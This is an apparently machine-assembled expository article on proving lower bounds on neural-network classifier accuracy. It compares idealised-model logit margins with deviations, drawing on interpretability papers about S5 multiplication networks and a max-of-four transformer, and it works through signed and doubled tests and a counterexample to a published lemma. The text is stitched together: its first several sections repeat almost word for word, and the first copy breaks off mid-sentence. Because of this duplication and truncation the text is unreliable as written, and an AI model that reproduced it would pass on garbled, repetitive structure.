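# Certifying a classifier's accuracy over a finite set of inputs by comparing logit margins with logit deviations

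## Classifiers, finite input sets and proofs of accuracy

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one answer from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, for every answer and returns the answer with the highest logit. Many systems also convert the logits into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so the answer doesn't change. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier returns the right answer. On a small problem, anyone can find the accuracy by running the network on every input. For some networks, it takes less computation to prove that the accuracy is at least a certain figure, by comparing the network with a simpler model whose behaviour is easier to work out.

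Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the general approach of turning an explanation of how a network works into a proof about how well it works. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025), stated it as an explicit comparison. A network must be right on an input whenever the simpler model favours the right answer by more than the two models' scores can differ. Both groups work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the procedure a trained network carries out by studying its weights. Wu and colleagues complain that the field too often relies on human intuition to judge its explanations, and a proof is a much stricter test.

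### Logits, margins and accuracy

The simplest of the tasks is multiplication in the group S5. The elements of S5 are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and to multiply two of them is to carry out one rearrangement after the other, which gives a third. An input is an ordered pair (x, y), so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs, and on each one the network produces 120 logits, one for every candidate product z. Wu and colleagues use a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, whose logits follow the formula

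f(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Each hidden unit i holds one number for x and one for y. It adds them and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. It then multiplies the result by a third number, which depends on the candidate z. The logit for z is the sum of these products over all units, plus a constant for z.

Gross and colleagues study a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It has 64 possible answers and 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

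Whether the classifier gets an input right depends only on differences between logits. The margin on an input is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit of any wrong answer. If the correct product's logit is 7.1 and the largest of the 119 wrong ones is 6.8, the margin is 0.3 and the classifier is right. A negative margin means an error, and both papers also count a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as a failure. Gross and colleagues subtract the correct logit from the others instead, so in their notation a correct answer gives a negative number.

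Defining accuracy over a set of inputs requires a distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. Accuracy is the expected value of a score that equals 1 when the margin is positive and 0 otherwise, regardless of the margin's size. Both papers use the uniform distribution, which gives every input the same weight, so accuracy is the fraction of inputs that the network classifies correctly. For example, a network that is right on 14,256 of the 14,400 pairs has an accuracy of 99%.

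Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of distribution. The network in that example fails on 144 pairs, so its accuracy would be zero for a user who needed only those pairs. Gross and colleagues point out that their programs determine which groups of inputs the network provably gets right in one step and add up the results in another, so changing the weights in the sum gives a bound for a different distribution. They warn that the new bound may be poor if the distribution gives more weight to inputs on which the original proof used little computation.

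The finite sets here include the training data, so "accuracy" below means accuracy on every valid input, rather than the usual score on held-out examples. Wu and colleagues train on 40% of the pairs and then consider accuracy on all of them. The transformer's training run used 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the total.

### Estimates, exact counts and lower bounds

A reported accuracy of 99.9% can mean several things, but the figure most often comes from a sample. If a classifier labels 10,000 random sequences correctly, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.03%. On the full set of 16.8 million sequences, that still allows up to about 5,000 failures. The calculation doesn't identify which sequences those would be, and the confidence level is valid only if the sample was random.

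A brute-force check removes the uncertainty by running the network on every input in the set. Gross and colleagues did this for lists of four numbers, which they estimate took about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations per network, and found an average accuracy of 0.9992 over 151 trained networks. They chose four because it was the longest list for which the check was feasible. Each extra number makes the input set 64 times larger, and they estimate that checking lists of twenty would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. For lists of five, ten and twenty, they therefore estimated accuracy from a sample, drawing some inputs more often than others and correcting for this in the average.

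Like a brute-force check, a proved lower bound on accuracy has no confidence level. If the proof is right, the accuracy is at least the stated figure. Like sampling, a proof can take much less computation than checking the whole set, but the bound may be lower than the true accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network is proved to classify correctly, so an input without a proof counts as a failure even if the network gets it right. A certified accuracy of 60% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of 100%.

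Lower bounds of this sort apply to one network with fixed weights, over its entire input set. Two better-known kinds of guarantee differ in scope. Most earlier work on formally verifying neural networks proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input leave the answer unchanged. Generalisation bounds, from statistical learning theory, apply to the networks that a training procedure tends to produce.

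### Verifiers and untrusted explanations

A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights, and possibly an explanation of how the network works, and returns a number. The verifier is sound if that number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Wu and colleagues write this requirement as V(θ, G, π) ≤ α(θ), where θ is the weights, G is the group, π is the explanation encoded as a string, and α(θ) is the true accuracy. The inequality has to hold for every string π, including mistaken or deliberately misleading ones. Without that condition, π could simply be the figure "100%", and a verifier could return that figure without checking it.

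A sound verifier can use an explanation of a classifier without assuming that the explanation is correct. Similarly, finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but if a stranger proposes two factors, you can check them by multiplying, without trusting the stranger. The verifier checks the parts of the explanation that it can check with little computation, and measures the rest against the classifier's actual weights.

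In the S5 case, the string assigns each hidden unit a few objects from group theory, including a finite set of vectors that the group should permute. The verifier checks that the group does permute them and that certain other quantities agree across the units that should share them. It then uses the string to build an idealised model, a simplified network that follows the explanation exactly, and bounds the deviation, which is how far the original network's logits can lie from the idealised ones. A wrong explanation can lower the certified accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. Either a check fails and the verifier can soundly return 0, or the idealised model differs from the original, in which case the deviation is large, few inputs pass the comparison with the margin, and the certified accuracy drops, possibly to zero.

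Wu and colleagues found the automated search for explanations fragile, especially a step that sorts vectors into clusters, so for each network they ran the search several times and kept the string that gave the highest bound. With a sound verifier every bound is true, including the highest, whereas reporting the best of several sampled estimates would bias the result upwards.

The time spent on that search does not count towards the verifier's running time, and neither do the weeks or months in which people worked out what to search for. I think it is fair to count only the checking when the aim is to test an explanation, but

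## Classifiers, finite input sets and proofs of accuracy

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one answer from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, for every answer and returns the answer with the highest logit. Many systems also convert the logits into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so the returned answer stays the same. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier returns the right answer. On a small problem, anyone can find it by running the network on every input. For some networks, it takes less computation to prove that the accuracy is at least a certain figure by comparing the network with a simpler model whose behaviour is easier to work out.

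*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach of turning an explanation of how a network works into a proof about how well it works. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) makes this an explicit comparison between the network and a simpler model. The network must be right on an input whenever the simpler model favours the right answer by more than the two models' scores can differ. Both groups work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the procedure a trained network carries out from its weights. Wu and colleagues criticise many papers in the field for relying on human intuition to judge their explanations, and a proof is a much stricter test.

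### Logits, margins and accuracy

One task on which researchers have tried this is multiplication in the group S5. The elements of S5 are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and to multiply two of them is to carry out one rearrangement after the other, which gives a third. An input is an ordered pair (x, y), so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs, and on each one the network produces 120 logits, one for every candidate product z. Wu and colleagues use a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, whose logits follow the formula

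f(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Each hidden unit i adds a number that depends on x to one that depends on y, and the ReLU function replaces a negative sum with zero. The unit then multiplies the result by a third number, which depends on the candidate z. The logit for z is the sum of these products over all units, plus a constant that depends on z.

Gross and colleagues study a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are 64 possible answers and 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

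Whether the classifier gets an input right depends only on differences between logits. The margin on an input is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit of any wrong answer. If the correct product has a logit of 7.1 and the highest logit among the 119 wrong ones is 6.8, the margin is 0.3 and the classifier is right. A negative margin means an error, and a margin of zero is a tie, which both papers count as a failure. Gross and colleagues instead subtract the correct logit from the others, so a correct answer gives a negative number in their notation.

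Defining accuracy over a set of inputs requires a distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. Accuracy is the expected value of a score that equals 1 when the margin is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer counts the same however large its margin is. Both papers use the uniform distribution, which gives every input the same weight, so accuracy is the fraction of inputs the network classifies correctly. For example, a network that is right on 14,256 of the 14,400 pairs has an accuracy of 99%.

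A network's accuracy depends on the choice of input distribution. The network in that example fails on 144 pairs, so its accuracy would be zero for a user who needed only those pairs. Gross and colleagues point out that their programs first bound the performance on separate groups of inputs and then combine the results in a weighted sum, so changing the weights gives a bound for a different distribution. They warn that the new bound may be poor if the distribution gives more weight to inputs that received little computation in the original proof.

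The finite sets here also include the training data. Wu and colleagues train on 40% of the pairs and then consider accuracy on all of them, while each transformer's training run used 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the total. "Accuracy" here therefore means accuracy over every valid input, rather than the usual score on held-out examples.

### Estimates, exact counts and lower bounds

A reported accuracy of 99.9% can mean several things, but most often it is an estimate from a sample. If a classifier gets all of 10,000 random sequences right, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.03%. On the full set of 16.8 million sequences, that still allows about 5,000 failures. We can't tell from the calculation which sequences would fail, and the confidence level depends on the sample being random.

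A brute-force check removes the uncertainty by running the network on every input in the set. Gross and colleagues did this for lists of four numbers, using what they estimate to be about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations (some 140 trillion), and found an average accuracy of 0.9992 over 151 trained networks. They chose four because it was the longest length for which the check was feasible. Every extra number multiplies the size of the input set by 64, and they estimate that lists of twenty would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. For lists of five, ten and twenty, they therefore estimated accuracy from a sample, drawing some inputs more often than others and correcting for this in the average.

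Like a brute-force check, a proved lower bound carries no confidence level. If the proof is right, the accuracy is at least the stated figure. Like sampling, it can take much less computation than going through the whole set, but the figure may be too low. Certified accuracy is the share of the input set on which the network is proved to give the correct answer, and an input without a proof counts as a failure even if the network gets it right. A network with a certified accuracy of 60% could therefore have a true accuracy of 100%.

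A lower bound of this sort applies to one network with fixed weights, over its entire input set. Most earlier work on formally verifying neural networks instead proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input leave the answer unchanged. Generalisation bounds from statistical learning theory apply to the networks that a training procedure tends to produce.

### Verifiers and untrusted explanations

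A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights, and possibly an explanation of how the network works, and returns a number. It is sound if that number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Wu and colleagues write this requirement as V(θ, G, π) ≤ α(θ), where θ stands for the weights, G for the group, π for the explanation encoded as a string, and α(θ) for the true accuracy. The inequality must hold for every string π, including mistaken or deliberately misleading ones. Without that condition, the verifier could just return an accuracy written in the string, such as 100%.

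A sound verifier can use an explanation even if nobody vouches for it. Similarly, finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but one multiplication is enough to check two proposed factors, whoever proposed them. The verifier checks the parts of the explanation that it can check with little computation, and measures the rest against the actual weights.

In the S5 case, the string assigns each hidden unit a few group-theoretic objects, including a finite set of vectors that the group should permute. The verifier checks that it does, and that certain other quantities agree across the units that should share them. It then uses the string to build an idealised model, a simplified network that follows the explanation exactly, and bounds the deviation, which is how far the original network's logits can be from the idealised ones. A wrong explanation can weaken the accuracy bound but cannot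 push it above the true accuracy. Either a check fails, and the verifier can soundly return 0, or the idealised model differs greatly from the original. In the second case the deviation is large, so few inputs pass the comparison with the margin and the certified accuracy drops, possibly to zero.

Wu and colleagues found their automated search for explanations fragile, especially a step that sorts vectors into clusters, so they ran the search several times for each network and kept the string that gave the highest bound. With a sound verifier, every one of these bounds is true, so reporting the highest does not introduce the upward bias that would come from picking the best of several sampled estimates.

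The verifier's running time excludes the time spent on that search and the human work of figuring out what to search for. This is a fair way to count when the aim is to test an explanation, but it leaves out most of the total effort. Someone who only wants to know the accuracy of one S5 network would do better to run it on all 14,400 pairs, which takes a couple of seconds.

Gross and colleagues instead wrote programs that take only the weights as input, and used the explanation to design the programs. For example, they found that large numbers have most of the influence over the transformer's answer, so they wrote programs that group sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. They wrote 102 programs in all. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts the version that takes the explanation as a separate input, V(θ, E), and treats it as a way to assess any explanation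 of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it.

### From a program run to a proof

The claim that a network is right on at least 95% of its inputs is a statement about a finite table of numbers, the weights, and one can prove it like any other mathematical statement. Gross and colleagues build the proof from a general argument about a program and a trace of that program's execution. The program takes a network's weights and computes a number. The argument, which people write once, shows that for any weights this number is at most the network's accuracy. The trace records each step the program took on one particular network's weights, ending in some number b. Anyone who accepts the argument and checks the trace line by line must accept that this network's accuracy is at least b.

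For the brute-force check, the general argument takes one line, since the program's output equals the accuracy by definition. For programs that need less computation, it fills many pages. The trace is still far longer, because the list of weights alone is longer than any argument a person would reasonably write. Gross and colleagues therefore take the length of the trace as the length of the proof, and print only the general arguments. Wu and colleagues note that a trace's length grows in proportion to the program's running time, so running time can serve as a measure of proof length. The choice of formal system hardly matters, provided that the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length, as it does in ordinary set theory.

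We can measure the running time by its growth rate, by counting operations or by timing the program. A growth rate describes how the number of operations changes with the size of the task. On a group of |G| elements with m hidden units, a brute-force check needs on the order of m|G| operations for each of |G|² pairs, or m|G|³ in total, so doubling the size of the group multiplies the work by eight. For S5 the total is about 221 million, leaving out constant factors. Gross and colleagues also count floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) by running their code on placeholder arrays that record only their own shapes. Where a program splits a matrix into simpler pieces, they count only the operations needed to verify that the pieces multiply back to the original, since a proof requires only that check. Wu and colleagues report elapsed seconds as a proxy, which is easier but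 depends on the processor and on how carefully the code was written.

Both papers leave a gap in their proofs because the general arguments concern exact real numbers, whereas the programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Gross and colleagues spell out the extra error terms that a complete proof would need and leave them to future work.

### Tightness against compactness

Some sound verifiers don't use an explanation. The one that takes the least computation returns 0 whatever the weights are. Every network has an accuracy of at least 0%, so this bound is true but vacuous, meaning that it gives almost no information. The brute-force check is at the opposite extreme. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, describes it as a perfect bound that takes the most computation to evaluate.

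Other verifiers fall between these extremes and can be compared by their tightness and compactness. Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy, so a verifier that proves 72% for a network with an accuracy of 90% has a tightness of 0.8. Compactness measures how little computation the proof takes, and a proof is compact if checking it takes less computation than brute force. Computing tightness requires the true accuracy, which a compact proof is meant to spare us from computing. The brute-force accuracy is available for the S5 task and for lists of four numbers. For longer lists, the true accuracy is estimated from a sample, so the tightness is also an estimate, even though the bound is proven.

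Making a proof shorter conflicts with making its bound tighter, as *Evaluating Explanations* notes. A shorter proof leaves some values uncomputed, and a sound verifier must assume they are whatever would hurt accuracy most, which lowers the bound. A good explanation reduces this trade-off by showing which computations one can skip without lowering the bound much, so *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes proof length as a measure of how well the proof's author understands the network.

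A verifier can trade tightness for compactness without using any understanding of the network. For example, it can run the network on a third of the inputs and count all the others as failures. This verifier is sound and takes a third as much computation as brute force, and its tightness is near one third for an accurate network. An explanation has to do better than this, and it can do so only by certifying inputs on which nobody has run the network.

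## When a margin outweighs a deviation

A verifier certifies an input when the idealised model's margin is large enough relative to the deviation. "Large enough" can be defined in several ways, and the choice affects how many inputs the verifier can certify and how much computation it needs.

### Three tests from one identity

Take a single input. Let g stand for the idealised model's logits, f for the original network's, y for the correct answer and z for any wrong answer. The original network ranks y above z when f_y − f_z is positive. Adding and subtracting the idealised logits gives

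f_y − f_z = (g_y − g_z) − [(g_y − f_y) + (f_z − g_z)].

The term g_y − g_z is the lead of y over z in the idealised model. The square bracket is how much of that lead is lost in the original network. It adds the fall in the correct answer's logit, g_y − f_y, to the rise in the wrong answer's logit, f_z − g_z. Either term can be negative. For example, if the correct logit is higher in the original network than in the idealised model, g_y − f_y is negative and increases the lead.

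The exact test requires the lead to exceed the bracket for every wrong answer:

g_y − g_z > (g_y − f_y) + (f_z − g_z) for all z ≠ y.

This is f_y > f_z with the same terms added to both sides, so an input passes if and only if the network gets it right. On its own, the test saves no computation, because evaluating it for all 119 wrong answers in S5 takes all 120 of the original network's logits, which a brute-force check also computes. It saves computation only if bounding the bracket for each wrong answer takes less work than evaluating it exactly.

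*The Sign Code* (2026) uses a test similar to the exact one. The paper compares a network with a simplified version whose logit differences depend only on a pattern of signs. Its "residual" is the gap between a logit difference in the network and the same difference in the simplified version. The two models can return different answers only if, for some rival answer, the residual is at least as large in absolute value as the simplified model's margin over that rival. Because the absolute value ignores the residual's direction, this test can fail to certify an input on which a large residual favours the correct answer.

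Wu and colleagues replace the 119 comparisons with one, which we can call the signed test:

g_y − max_{z≠y} g_z > max_{z≠y} |g_z − f_z| + (g_y − f_y).

The left side is the idealised margin, and the right side is the largest absolute difference over the wrong answers plus the signed difference on the correct one. Passing this test is enough because, for any wrong answer z, the lead g_y − g_z is at least the idealised margin and the rise f_z − g_z is at most the largest absolute difference. Substituting both bounds into the identity shows that f_y − f_z is at least the left side minus the right side, which is positive when the test passes.

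The signed test combines the smallest lead with the largest difference, even when they belong to different wrong answers, and it treats a fall in a wrong answer's logit as if it were a rise. Both simplifications can make the test stricter than necessary. But they let the verifier use the two models' weights to bound the largest difference in the wrong answers' logits, instead of computing those logits one by one. The correct answer has only one logit per model on each input, so computing its signed difference exactly takes on the order of m operations, where m is the number of hidden units. Over all the S5 pairs, that is about 1.8 million operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with 221 million for the brute-force check.

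The doubled test drops the signed term as well:

g_y − max_{z≠y} g_z > 2 × max_z |g_z − f_z|,

where the maximum on the right now covers every answer, including the correct one. It follows from the signed test because neither the fall in the correct logit nor the largest difference on a wrong answer can exceed that maximum. The verifier doesn't have to compute any of the original network's logits, and one bound on the absolute difference is enough. However, it now treats a rise in the correct answer's logit as if it were a fall.

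*ZeroMAG* (2026), a paper about generating add-on weights for models of brain-wave recordings, proves the doubled test for probabilities. If every class probability differs between two models by less than half the reference model's margin, both models have the same unique winner. The proof uses only the fact that a classifier returns the answer with the highest score, so it also works for logits. The margin there is the lead of whichever answer wins, and the paper points out that its result concerns agreement with the reference model, not with the true label, so both models could agree on a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues rule this out by measuring the margin from the correct answer, which they can look up in the group's multiplication table.

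Any input that passes the doubled test also passes the signed test, and any input that passes the signed test also passes the exact test. The formula that Wu and colleagues' verifiers use, Equation 12 in their appendix, is between the signed and doubled tests. It keeps the signed term but takes the largest absolute difference over all answers instead of only the wrong ones, so a single maximum applies to every input, whichever answer is correct. Its right side is never negative, so an input can pass only if the idealised model gets it right. The signed test's right side can be negative, so an input can pass even when the idealised model gets it wrong. For example, with g = (1, 1.2), f = (3, 1.2) and the first answer correct, the idealised margin is −0.2 and the right side is 0 + (1 − 3) = −2, so the test correctly certifies the original network.

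Logit changes that don't affect the answer can still raise the margin these tests require. Suppose every logit in the original network is 10 higher than in the idealised model. The two models then always agree, and the exact bracket is zero. In the signed test, the 10 from the wrong answers cancels the −10 from the correct one, but the doubled test requires a margin above 20. If every logit is 10 lower instead, the signed test also requires a margin above 20, because it uses only the size of the deviations on the wrong answers, not their sign. A verifier could avoid this problem by subtracting a common shift before comparing the models.

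### The tests on four inputs

A small example shows how much each simplification can weaken the test. It has four inputs and three possible answers, and the first answer is always correct. "Signed deviation" and "doubled deviation" are the right-hand sides of the two tests.

| Input | Idealised logits g | Original logits f | Idealised margin | Signed deviation | Doubled deviation | Original margin |
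|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 0) | (4.6, 1.3, 0.2) | 4 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 3.3 |
| B | (3, 2, 0) | (2.9, 2.2, 1.2) | 1 | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.7 |
| C | (3, 1, 1) | (4.2, 1.3, 0.9) | 2 | 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 2.9 |
| D | (1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | −0.2 |

The original network is right on A, B and C and wrong on D, so its accuracy is 3/4. The exact test certifies all three correct inputs. The signed test certifies A and C (2/4), and the doubled test certifies only A (1/4).

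Input A is easy. The two models' logits differ by at most 0.4, and the idealised margin is ten times that.

The signed test fails to certify input B because it compares the lead over one wrong answer with the rise in another's logit. In the idealised model, the correct answer leads the second answer by 1 and the third by 3. In the original network, the correct answer's logit is 0.1 lower, the second's is 0.2 higher, and the third's is 1.2 higher. The exact test checks each wrong answer separately, and B passes because 1 exceeds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and 3 exceeds 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. The signed test compares the smaller lead, 1, with the larger total, 1.3.

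On input C the largest difference is on the correct answer, whose logit is 1.2 higher in the original network than in the idealised model. This makes the original network more secure on C, so the signed test gives a negative deviation. The doubled test fails because it requires a margin above 2.4.

Subtracting the deviation from the idealised margin also gives a lower bound on the original margin. The signed test gives 4 − 0.7 = 3.3 for A and 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 for C. Both bounds equal the true margins on these inputs, because the wrong answer whose logit rises most also has the highest, or tied highest, logit of any wrong answer in the idealised model.

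### Why one largest difference is not enough

The idealised margin must exceed twice the largest absolute logit difference to certify an input, because the correct logit can fall while a wrong one rises. On input D, the margin is 1 and no logit differs by more than 0.6, yet the original network returns the second answer. The correct logit fell by 0.6 and a wrong one rose by 0.6, which reduced the margin by 1.2.

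The undoubled comparison would accept A, C and D out of the four inputs, giving an accuracy of 3/4. This matches the true accuracy only because the comparison accepts one misclassified input and rejects one correctly classified input, B. Without B in the set, it would give 3/3 when the true accuracy is 2/3, so a verifier that used it would not be sound.

A verifier that has only the idealised margin M and the largest absolute difference cannot use a factor smaller than two. If that difference is M/2, the correct logit could fall by M/2 while its closest rival rises by M/2, and the two would tie. To certify more inputs, the verifier needs more information, such as the sign of the change in the correct logit.

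Lemma G.2, in the appendix of Wu and colleagues' paper, uses the undoubled comparison. It starts from a lower bound on one model's margin and shows that a second model's accuracy is at least the share of inputs on which the margin exceeds a sum of three terms. By the preceding lemma, that sum is an upper bound on the largest absolute difference between the two models' logits. The comparison uses the sum without a factor of two or a signed term. The statement is the same in the conference version and the earlier preprint by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. In both, the proof is a single sentence stating that the result follows immediately from the preceding lemma.

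Read literally, the lemma is false, and a version of input D gives a counterexample. The group has three elements, and the first network has nine hidden units, one for each pair of inputs. Unit (a, b) has l(x) = 1 if x = a and 0 otherwise, and r(y) = 0 if y = b and −1 otherwise, so after the ReLU it outputs 1 on the pair (a, b) and 0 on the other eight. With output weights of 1 for the correct product and 0 for the others, the margin is exactly 1 on every pair. The second network differs only in the constants added to the logits, which are 0.6 lower for the first group element and 0.6 higher for the second. All the other weights agree, so the lemma's three-term sum is 0.6. The margin exceeds this on every pair, so the lemma implies that the second network has 100% accuracy. But on the three pairs whose product is the first element, the second network's logits are (0.4, 0.6, 0), so it returns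 the second element and its accuracy is 6/9.

The mistake doesn't seem to affect the published accuracy bounds. According to the appendix, both of Wu and colleagues' verifiers take only the bound on the largest difference from Lemma G.2, then add the signed term as in Equation 12. Their main text also includes the signed term. Adding the signed term to the lemma, or doubling the sum, would correct the statement. The lemma also swaps the paper's usual symbols, using θ for the model with the known margin instead of the original network. The order of subtraction doesn't matter for an absolute difference, but the signed term has to be the other model's correct logit minus the certified model's.

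### From single inputs to certified accuracy

Each input passes or fails its own test, and the certified accuracy is the share of inputs that pass. The network classifies every passing input correctly, so the certified accuracy can't exceed the true accuracy.

The verifier rarely has both the exact idealised margin and the exact deviation. Instead, it has a lower bound M on the margin and an upper bound L on the deviation. If M > L, the idealised margin also exceeds the deviation, so the test remains valid.

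The verifier can compute M and L separately for each input or use the same values for many inputs. One of Wu and colleagues' verifiers uses an idealised model whose symmetry gives every pair the same margin, so it compares this single M with a separate L(x, y) for each pair. Another, which they built from an earlier explanation of the same networks, has a margin bound M(z) for each product z and compares it with the largest L(x, y) among the pairs whose product is z. In S5 every product comes from exactly 120 pairs, so this verifier accepts or rejects pairs in batches of 120, and one pair with too large a deviation makes it reject the other 119 as well. Because the batches are the same size, the share of products that pass is also a valid lower bound on the share of pairs classified correctly.

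Using one worst-case deviation for the whole input set takes the least computation. Lemma G.2 includes a second formula that does this by replacing the quantities that depend on x and y with their largest values. Wu and colleagues give the operation count as order m|G|² for the per-input formula and order m|G| for the worst-case formula. For S5 these are about 1.8 million and 15,000 operations, again without constant factors. Computing the signed term exactly for every pair would raise the count back to order m|G|², so keeping it at order m|G| requires either the doubled test or a bound on the signed term that takes little computation.

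Testing every input against a single worst case is weaker because the worst input sets the standard for all the others. If the example had a fifth input with a deviation of 5, a verifier using one deviation for the whole set would reject A and C, whose margins are 4 and 2, although nothing about A or C had changed. If the verifier also uses a single margin, all inputs pass or fail together, so the certified accuracy is either 100% or 0%. On the original four inputs, the smallest margin is 1 and the largest signed deviation is 1.3, so this verifier would certify 0%, while applying the signed test to each input separately certifies 2/4.

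An average deviation can't simply replace the worst case, because the average can be small while the deviation on some inputs is large. *ZeroMAG* similarly notes that a small average discrepancy on a subset of the training data does not bound the discrepancy on every new query. *The Sign Code* does use an average, through Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. Suppose the simplified model has a margin of 1 over one rival on some group of inputs, and the squared residual averages 0.01 there. Then at most 1% of those inputs can have a residual of 1 or more, so at most 1% can switch to that rival. To cover every rival, these percentages have to be added. With 119 rivals at 1% each, the total is 119% and the bound is vacuous, so this method works best when there are few possible answers or the residuals are very small.

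### Ties and failed tests

All the tests use a strict inequality because a tie counts as a failure. For example, if g = (1, 0) and f = (0.5, 0.5), the idealised margin is 1, and so are the signed and doubled deviations. A test that accepted equality would certify this input, even though the original network's two logits are tied and its answer depends on how the program breaks ties.

Other papers treat ties differently. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) assumes that the classifier picks arbitrarily among the tied answers, and defines the margin as the chosen answer's lead, so the margin can be zero but never negative. *The Sign Code* assumes that ties don't occur. A strict test needs neither assumption. At worst, it rejects an input that the classifier would have got right by breaking a tie correctly, which lowers the bound but keeps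 it sound. A tie between two wrong answers, such as the one in the idealised logits for C, doesn't affect the test.

The network can still be right on an input that fails the signed or doubled test. Inputs B and D both have an idealised margin of 1, and both fail. The network is right on B and wrong on D, even though B has the larger deviation under both tests (1.3 against 1.2 in the signed test, and 2.4 against 1.2 in the doubled test). Any cut-off that rejects large deviations but accepts B would therefore also accept D. Proving an error would take a different argument, showing that some wrong answer's logit is at least as high as the correct one's.

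If only a few inputs fail, a verifier can run the network on just those and recover the exact accuracy. For S5, if 5% of the pairs failed, the verifier would run the network on 720 pairs, which takes a twentieth of the compute of a brute-force check. If every pair fails, this saves no compute.

A failure may come from a network error, a poor explanation or overly pessimistic bounds. Wu and colleagues therefore regard a tight accuracy bound as strong evidence for an explanation but don't regard a poor bound as strong evidence against one. They suggest that some worst-case assumptions in their verifier for the earlier explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary, since turning an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is an informal step.

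## Bounding the deviation without computing every logit

Computing the deviation directly on every pair (x, y) takes as much work as a brute-force check, on the order of m|G|³ operations for m hidden units and a group of |G| elements. Wu and colleagues reduce this work with Lemma G.1, which bounds the largest absolute logit difference without computing the logits. The lemma holds for any two networks with their one-hidden-layer design, even if neither multiplies group elements correctly.

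### Weight, hidden-layer and bias errors

Let hᵢ = ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)] be the output of hidden unit i in the original network, and let a tilde mark the same quantity in the idealised model. The logits are then f(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z)hᵢ and g(z) = b̃(z) + Σᵢ ũᵢ(z)h̃ᵢ. Subtracting one from the other, and then subtracting and adding the mixed sum Σᵢ ũᵢ(z)hᵢ, gives

f(z) − g(z) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(z) − ũᵢ(z)] hᵢ + Σᵢ ũᵢ(z) [hᵢ − h̃ᵢ] + [b(z) − b̃(z)].

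The first sum is the effect of errors in the output weights, the second is the effect of errors in the hidden layer, and the last bracket is the error in the bias, the constant added to each logit. This equation is exact, but the lemma replaces each part with its absolute value, which loses any cancellation between the parts. It also takes each part's largest value over all answers separately, so the total may combine the output-weight error of one answer with the bias error of another.

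The two sums still depend on z, x and y together. To separate them, the lemma uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: if you multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products, the total is at most the product of the lists' lengths. "Length" here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, written ‖·‖. For every answer z,

|f(z) − g(z)| ≤ A‖h‖ + B‖h − h̃‖ + C.

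Each answer has a list of 128 output weights and a corresponding list of errors in those weights. A is the largest Euclidean length of any answer's error list, and B is the largest Euclidean length of any answer's weight list in the idealised model. Wu and colleagues write both as a matrix norm with the subscript 2,∞. C is the largest absolute bias error, which is the infinity norm of the list of bias errors.

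A, B and C don't depend on the input, so the verifier computes them once, in order m|G| operations. For each pair, it then computes only the two hidden layers and two lengths, which takes order m operations. There are |G|² pairs, so the total is of order m|G|².

Cauchy–Schwarz saves computation by bounding the second sum by the product of the lengths of ũ(z) and h − h̃. Adding up |ũᵢ(z)| × |hᵢ − h̃ᵢ| over the units would give a bound at least as tight, but it would have to be recomputed for every answer on every pair, which brings the computation back to m|G|³.

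The bound ignores the angle between the two lists, so it can overstate the errors' effect on a logit. For example, if the output-weight errors are (0.2, 0) and the hidden outputs are (0, 3), the errors don't change the logit, but the bound is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Cauchy–Schwarz is exact only when the lists are proportional. If the 128 output-weight errors pointed in a random direction, their typical effect on one logit would be about 1/√128, or 9%, of the bound, and the largest effect over 120 answers would be roughly a quarter of the bound. Structured errors can have effects closer to the bound.

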